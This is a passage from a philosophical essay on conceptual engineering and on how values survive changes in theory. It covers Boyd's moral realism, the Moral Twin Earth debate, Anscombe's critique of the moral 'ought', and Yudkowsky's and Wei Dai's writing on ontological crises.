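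Sawyer describes legal authority using a distinction from Brian Epstein. Carrying a concealed weapon can make someone a criminal, but only because a legislature passed a bill and courts upheld it. Epstein calls such background facts "anchors", and they differ between countries. Whoever controls the anchors for "criminal" decides who the word applies to. No institution has that control over "cruel" or "woman" in everyday speech.

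Words for groups of people raise the further question of who gets to change them, because members have to live with the description. Haslanger quotes the writer Trey Ellis, who objected when a newspaper backed replacing "Black" with "African-American". Ellis resented being told what to call himself by people who had decided the matter at a party he wasn't invited to. Haslanger accepts his point and offers her definitions as a resource for particular contexts.

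In *The Ethics of Conceptualization* (2025), Matthieu Queloz argues that a concept has authority over people's thinking if it meets a need they have, given their aims, abilities and circumstances. This standard does not depend on who proposes the concept. By this standard, precision is not always a merit. A tax office needs an exact definition of "income", but friends do not need an exact definition of "loyalty".

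Queloz applies this approach to a dispute over liberty between Ronald Dworkin and Bernard Williams. Dworkin wanted to define liberty so that it never conflicts with equality. He defined it roughly as the freedom to do as one likes with what is rightfully one's own, so a just tax takes no liberty away. Williams thought that people who lose a political fight over a tax and must then pay it may fairly say that it took away some of their freedom. Queloz argues that citizens who disagree and must go on living together need a concept that lets the losers say this. Dworkin's definition shows how a revision can bring in a new value unnoticed. Anyone who adopts it for the sake of consistency also accepts the substantive political claim that a just policy never restricts liberty.

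Judging concepts by the needs they serve reveals such effects, because it makes people ask what they could no longer say if a concept were revised. But some needs are bad. Slaveholders needed the idea that some people are slaves by nature. The test therefore requires a prior judgement about which needs are legitimate, as Haslanger's requires one about purposes. It is most useful among people who already agree on which needs are legitimate but have not noticed that their concept no longer serves those needs.

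### Predictive models as revisers of concepts

Some revisions of social concepts have no author who could defend them. In a conference talk, Wang (2026) argued that AI models are themselves conceptual engineers, since some of them construct their own versions of social concepts when they make predictions. These versions differ from the human ones because developers cannot avoid trade-offs, and they can replace the human ones once institutions rely on them. Wang adds that this can change how people understand themselves, and so change what the social groups are.

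A case from medicine illustrates the first part of the argument. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It was meant to find those with the greatest health needs, but it predicted the cost of each patient's care. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program ranked Black patients as less needy. Without that bias, the Black share of the patients it selected automatically would have risen from about 18 to 47 per cent.

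In that program, "high need" had come to mean "high cost", while the term and the principle that help should go to those who need it most stayed the same. This is the pattern of a persuasive definition, although no one intended to persuade. Aberdein's test could not have been applied, because no one had offered a definition or a reason for it.

It is less clear that such programs change the concept itself. Doctors did not start to believe that patients with low medical costs were healthy, and the researchers could identify the error only because they still had the ordinary concept of need and could compare the program's rankings with records of illness. Wang's stronger claim would hold where the ordinary concept has no such independent check, as may be the case with a lender's use of "creditworthy." If banks refuse loans to people with low scores, those people never get the chance to show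 that they would have repaid, and "creditworthy" gradually comes to mean having a high score.

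## Applying the scientific patterns to moral terms and values

A bank's use of "creditworthy" may go uncorrected, but the philosopher Richard Boyd argued that facts about what people need have been correcting our use of "good" for thousands of years, much as measurements corrected the use of "temperature". If he was right, a person who wants to do good can change moral theories and keep the same goal.

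### "Good" as a kind term

Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, adds a condition about knowledge to the causal account of reference. A term refers to a property if the property affects the term's users in ways that tend, over time, to make what they say using the term approximately true of it. The users can begin with serious mistakes. Boyd points out that Newtonians were talking about mass even though they were badly wrong about space and time.

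Boyd then needs a property for "good" to refer to, and he models it on health. No single feature makes a body healthy, but the features of a healthy body tend to occur together because they support one another. Doctors can discover which features matter, though some cases stay undecided even when all the facts are known. Boyd thinks goodness is a similar cluster, made up of the things that satisfy important human needs. These needs probably include friendship, cooperation, art, recreation and control over one's own life, as well as physical needs. In moderation these goods reinforce one another, and institutions such as democracy help hold them together. An act is good to the extent that it promotes the goods or whatever keeps them together.

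One objection is that most people have probably believed that morality rests on God's will, and if that belief is false, it is hard to see how they could have been talking about Boyd's cluster. Boyd replies that until Darwin, nearly all biologists thought God had designed each plant and animal, yet they built up the accurate knowledge of anatomy that Darwin relied on. Similarly, someone who thought that God commands kindness could still be right about which acts are kind and what they do for people. On this view, people who believed that morality rests on God's will were talking about goodness but were mistaken about it, just as Le Verrier was talking about Neptune when he got its distance wrong.

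Boyd's scientific precedents are less secure than he suggests. He says that biologists used "species" with roughly constant reference throughout the nineteenth century, but the word now has several candidate referents, which can group the same beetles differently, and "mass" had two. Something similar could happen to "good". Drawing on a later paper of Boyd's, Väyrynen suggests in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* that if two communities developed incompatible ways of achieving human flourishing, "good" might partially denote both, as "mass" does on Field's account. Someone trying to do good would then have to choose between them.

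### Moral Twin Earth

Since 1991 Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons have pressed a different objection, which adapts Putnam's story about the planet where "water" refers to XYZ:

1. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" much as we do. They apply it to acts, people and institutions, use it when they reason about well-being, and normally act on it.
2. Suppose that our use of "good" tracks whether an act produces the most happiness, while theirs tracks whether everyone could act on the same principle.
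3. On the causal account, our word and theirs then refer to different properties, just as the two words "water" do.
4. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth person. We call this good, and they say that it is not. By step 3 both statements can be true, so there is no disagreement.
5. But we and they plainly do disagree about what the surgeon should do.
6. So the causal account is wrong about "good", even if it is right about "water".

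Horgan and Timmons (1996), in *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, make a similar argument about Martians and draw a comparison with Kuhn. If the causal account were right, people with different enough moral outlooks would be unable to translate each other's moral words, and their quarrels would be misunderstandings. Horgan and Timmons think this could happen within one university department. Putnam described a colleague, whom they identify as Robert Nozick, who thought that all government spending on welfare, and even state schools, were wrong. Both men had thought hard about the question, and more thought seemed unlikely to make them agree. The causal account could imply that they had never disagreed, which seems strange.

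Peter Railton tentatively suggested defining "rational" by Lewis's method, but Horgan and Timmons argue that the method fails for moral words whichever beliefs go into the definition. If the definition includes a complete moral theory, Martians with another theory mean something else by "good". If it includes only what nearly everyone accepts, such as that right acts have something to do with human flourishing, too many properties fit it. Lewis faced the same trade-off with "Neptune", but there astronomers had learned from a telescope which clause to drop.

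Väyrynen replies that the story leaves out Boyd's condition about knowledge. If both communities keep reasoning without bias about what is good and come to agree, then the same property was probably guiding both all along, and Boyd's theory also implies that they disagreed at the start. If they keep reasoning this way but never agree, at least one of them is failing to learn about goodness. That community must have started too far from the truth, used worse methods, or given the word a different role. Väyrynen argues that in each of these cases it is no longer obvious that the two words refer to the same thing, so step 5 loses its support.

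This defends Boyd's theory well against that story, but it makes the reference of "good" depend on how an argument would end if it went on indefinitely. Putnam and Nozick could not know how theirs would end, but they could still see that they disagreed. Plunkett and Sundell's view of the dispute over "war" explains this better, since Putnam and Nozick may each be arguing about what "good" should guide people to do. A defender of Boyd can accept this and so reject step 4, but then knowing what "good" refers to will not settle what the surgeon should do.

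*The Intrapersonal Normative Twin Earth Argument* applies the objection to the concepts of a single person, which is the case that matters most for value translation. Suppose a woman at twenty judges acts by the happiness they produce, and at sixty by the duties they fulfil. Looking back, she says she used to be wrong. If a different property guided her use of "good" at each age, the simple causal account implies that she was not wrong and now just means something different by the word.

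Horgan and Timmons treat intuitions like the one in step 5 as evidence that other evidence could outweigh, so experiments are relevant. Tobia, Newman and Knobe's finding about the two senses of "water" also held for graduate students at elite universities. If "water" does not behave as Putnam supposed, the contrast between "water" and "good" is less sharp than the argument requires. In the survey in Pölzler and Wright's *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), most participants denied that there are objective truths about most or all moral issues. People with that view could say that the two communities disagree but that neither is mistaken. That would suit Horgan and Timmons, who reject moral realism, better than Boyd.

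Neither experiment was about Moral Twin Earth itself, and Hopster warns that surveys of this kind have no straightforward implications for the nature of morality. Jorn Sonderholm argues that the intuitions about Moral Twin Earth are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defend them in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

### Moral words that outlived a belief

Boyd thought "good" could survive the loss of belief in God. In her 1958 paper "Modern Moral Philosophy", Elizabeth Anscombe argued that the moral "ought" had survived it only as a word. In its ordinary use, "ought" concerns what something needs, as when we say a machine ought to be oiled. In its moral use, it expresses a verdict, as if some law bound the person. Anscombe thought this use made sense for people who believed in a divine lawgiver, as Jews, Christians and Stoics did. Modern philosophers had stopped believing in the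 lawgiver but kept the feeling of being bound. She compared this to keeping the notion of a criminal after criminal courts had been abolished and forgotten. She advised people to stop saying "morally wrong", if they could, and to say "unjust" or "untruthful" instead.

Alasdair MacIntyre made a similar comparison in his 1981 book *After Virtue*. Captain Cook's sailors noticed that Polynesian men and women did not eat together, and when they asked why, people could tell them little more than that it was taboo. From this, he inferred that the islanders had lost the beliefs that once made sense of the rule. MacIntyre was also struck by how easily Kamehameha II abolished the taboos in Hawaii in 1819. He asked why we should think any differently about our own words "good" and "right". He hoped to restore the background these words had lost, rather than abolish them, and he found it in Aristotle's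 account of what a human life is for.

The history is less secure than the comparison. The sailors had a poor grasp of the language and may not have understood the explanation. The Hawaiian taboos belonged to a working religion with priests and temples, which the king attacked when he abolished the taboos. Abolishing them wasn't quite so easy either, since a chief named Kekuaokalani took up arms for the old religion and died in battle that December. But the comparison doesn't depend on Hawaii, because a word can lose the beliefs that supported it and its users may not notice for a long time.

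Whether this happened to "ought" depends on which beliefs belong to the word's definition, a question Papineau raised about scientific terms. Some believers hold that God forbids lying because lying is wrong. If they lose their faith, they give up a belief about wrongness but keep the same concept. Others hold that being wrong just is being forbidden by God. For them, "wrong" turns out to refer to nothing, like "Vulcan". Vagueness about the definition was harmless for "Neptune", but here the definition determines whether "wrong" applies to lying or to nothing at all, and many believers have probably never had to decide which definition was theirs.

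A third possibility is that "ought" has acquired a new basis, as "monarch" did when custom replaced divine right. People who don't believe in a lawgiver also hold one another to account and feel bound by promises. Anscombe would say that this explains only their feeling of being bound, not why they are actually bound.

### Rescuing the utility function

Anscombe recommended dropping a concept once its support had gone. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends the opposite default in the Arbital article that describes the woman who values warmth. If a valued thing turns out to consist of something else, that other thing inherits its value. He calls this "rescuing the utility function", after the astronomers' rule of saving the phenomena. Just as Copernicus still had to explain why the Sun appears to rise, someone who preferred warm summers to cold winters should still prefer them after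 learning what heat is.

Yudkowsky does not claim that physics requires this, but he points out that it doesn't require the gloomy alternative either. "There is no heat, only moving particles" adds to the scientific finding a judgement that only the basic ingredients of the world can matter. People know that a sock is nothing but woven threads, and they do not conclude that they are wearing no socks.

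The default is harder to apply to the woman who believed in caloric, because caloric does not exist and so does not consist of anything. She first liked warmth, then came to believe that warmth is a fluid, and then concluded that the fluid is what has value. Since warmth is not a fluid, she can give up her goal, value electricity as the nearest thing to caloric, or go back to valuing warmth itself.

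Suppose she spends the next year acting on her choice. If she gives up, she will do nothing. If she chooses electricity, she will charge ten batteries, and if she chooses warmth, she will heat ten rooms. The table shows what each of her possible later selves would think each year was worth.

| Judge | Doing nothing | Ten charged batteries | Ten heated rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The self who gave up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
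| The self who values electricity | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The self who values warmth | 0 | 0 | 10 |

None of these selves would gain, by her own standards, from becoming another. The self who gave up is indifferent, and if batteries and firewood cost money, she would rather stay as she is. So every choice is stable once the woman has made it. A self who valued only the number of thermometers in the house would be just as stable. Requiring consistency rules out people who want contradictory things, but it can't guide the woman while she is still deciding, because she has not yet adopted any of these selves' standards.

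Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the feelings she still has. She would never have come to value caloric without the false theory, but she would have liked warmth anyway. He also suggests imagining that she had always known what heat is and that nobody had told her to be upset about it. She would probably have grown up valuing warm rooms and seen nothing odd in that.

This is persuasive for caloric, partly because so little depended on the theory. Other values depend more on the theories behind them. Arbital's example is the belief that every person has a soul equal in the sight of God, which helped to turn people against slavery. Someone who stops believing in souls and returns to the feelings that preceded that belief might find that she is loyal to her relatives but not much concerned about strangers. A theory of property need not depend on any false claim about the world, so someone who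 holds one could keep all of it after learning that her possessions are made of atoms. The article leaves open how much explicit theory to keep. One suggestion is to work out each rule's consequences and reject any rule that horrifies us, though the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little we care about a glorious death in battle.

### When one valued thing turns out to be two

The default rule still applies when someone has valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing called "warmth", and it assigns the value to both kinds. This preserves her old verdicts as long as she can have both, since she always welcomed each.

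Splitting a value in two does not settle how much of one is worth how much of the other. Someone who thinks there is only one kind of warmth can compare amounts by how hot things feel. Once she learns that the heat of a fire is measured in joules and the heat of a chili in Scoville units, she has no law of physics to convert one into the other. With "mass", by contrast, a formula links rest mass to relativistic mass at any speed. The closest link between the two kinds of heat is that capsaicin, the substance that makes chilies hot, activates a nerve receptor that also responds to painful heat. She could use that receptor's response as a common scale, but she would then be valuing a sensation, not a condition of the world.

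### Doubts about whether values survive

In 2012 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about ethics and decision theory, questioned whether people translate their values at all. Imagine a robot whose goal is to collect spare change. If somebody replaces its model of the world with one that contains only particles, the robot crashes because its goal is defined in terms of coins. People don't fail in this way when they learn that the world consists of particles. Wei Dai's explanation is that we never replace the old model. We keep thinking in terms of ourselves, other people and ordinary matter, and consult physics when we need it. For example, a nurse can relieve someone's pain without knowing which particle movements make up the pain.

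If that is right, the warmth example makes translation look easier than it is, because a person who learns the kinetic theory of heat can still enjoy fires under the old description. Wei Dai doubts that keeping the old description will always work. For example, if engineers could copy minds, someone who believed in one vote per person would have to decide whether a thousand copies of one voter get a thousand votes, and the everyday model doesn't cover that case.

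Wei Dai also doubts that a good translation must exist, because evolution put our everyday model together piece by piece and there may be no principled way to map it onto physics. People who dislike arbitrary choices might then have good reason to conclude that nothing matters. The scientific cases suggest a different problem, which is that old concepts such as "mass" and "species" usually have too many successors. This is only a little more comforting, because someone who will not choose arbitrarily is as stuck with two equally good translations as with none.

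The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks why anyone who doesn't believe in objective moral truth should bother to make their values systematic, when they could do whatever seems right in each case. That may be enough for most of life, but not for people who have to write the election law before the copies arrive.

People often give losing faith in God as their first example of an ontological crisis, but Wei Dai thinks it is a mild one, since the believer's world still contains the same people and matter. Anscombe's argument suggests that this is the wrong way to judge how severe the crisis is, because removing one thing from the list of what exists may leave a value without a basis, as the loss of the ether did for Oliver Lodge.

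Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked in 2022 which human values would fit into a much more sophisticated picture of the world. His first example is a person who disapproves of betting. Decision theory treats every act with an uncertain result as a kind of bet, including getting out of bed, so she seems to disapprove of everything. Another example is happiness. If happiness is a signal that things are going better than expected, then producing it on purpose interferes with a signal people need to act well. Ngo suspects that many values began as rules of thumb for satisfying simpler drives, and that such rules are often too messy to hold up under close study.

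The betting example does not show much, because a person who disapproved of betting had casinos in mind. Roulette still differs from buying groceries even if decision theory counts both as bets. The worry is more serious when the new theory removes the old boundary, as copying people would do to "the same person". Replying that anything that fails to survive was never a real value would not help anyone find out which of the things they care about are values, because it only makes values safe by definition.

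### What could count as a test

Scientists could check their concept of temperature, as Regnault did by comparing thermometers. Boyd thinks that ethics has a counterpart to this. He says observation plays the same part in moral reasoning as it does in science. We observe other people and ourselves, and historical events serve as experiments. In his view, people could not have understood how democracy helps to hold human goods together until some democracies existed, and only after those first attempts could they see how deeply peculiar slavery was.

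Such observations can show that people live better under one arrangement than another, but not that "good" refers to living better. Someone who thought that goodness was obedience to God could accept every observation and draw a different conclusion. Boyd's defence of moral reasoning is not enough here either. He argues that moral thinkers can't be faulted for adjusting their observations, theories and methods to fit one another, because scientists do the same. That seems right, but Regnault's thermometers could give conflicting readings whatever he believed, and it is less clear what could go wrong for a moral theory in the same way.

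Prediction does not settle every question about scientific concepts either, including the choice between the two candidates for "mass". Either choice was harmless because anyone could go on calculating with both quantities. A person usually can't pursue two versions of a goal in the same way. For example, the woman can't spend the same money on both batteries and heating a room.

Her judgements of particular cases before the theory changed do give her one kind of evidence. She preferred a warm kitchen to a cold one and a fire to an empty grate. Valuing warmth again reproduces all these judgements, while valuing electricity reproduces none of them. This is the best reason to reject electricity, and it does not depend on what her later self will think. But it gives her judgements about kitchens more authority than her belief that caloric was what mattered, and she might have ranked them the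 other way round. Her old judgements also can't decide between candidates that agreed about every past case, as they did for the tepid room and for the two kinds of death before ventilators.

**Reflective endorsement.** Many philosophers would test a translated value by whether the person accepts it after informed reflection, as in Brandt's account of rational desires. The test is worthless if she is asked only after the translation, because every self in the table would accept the choice that produced her. It works better when done in advance and more than once. The woman could write down her judgements before she studies physics, then hear the arguments for each option in different orders on different days. If her answer changes with the order, she has not found out what she values. This test resembles Regnault's because its results can disagree with one another even if she wants them to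 match. Like his, it might also pass more than one candidate, since Putnam and Nozick could each give the same answers every time and still disagree about welfare.

**Function.** Another answer is to ask what the value did for the people who held it, and whether the translation still does it. This test would work for the moral "ought" much as it worked for phlogiston. Belief in a divine law helped people hold one another to account, led them to treat some acts as forbidden however much they wanted to do them, and gave them confidence that wrongdoers would answer for what they had done even if no one ever caught them. Secular morality can do the first and perhaps the second, but not the third. Chemists lost an explanation when they gave up phlogiston, and physicists eventually replaced it. But no later discovery seems likely to give a mother confidence that her child's killer, who died rich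 and unsuspected, will answer for the murder.
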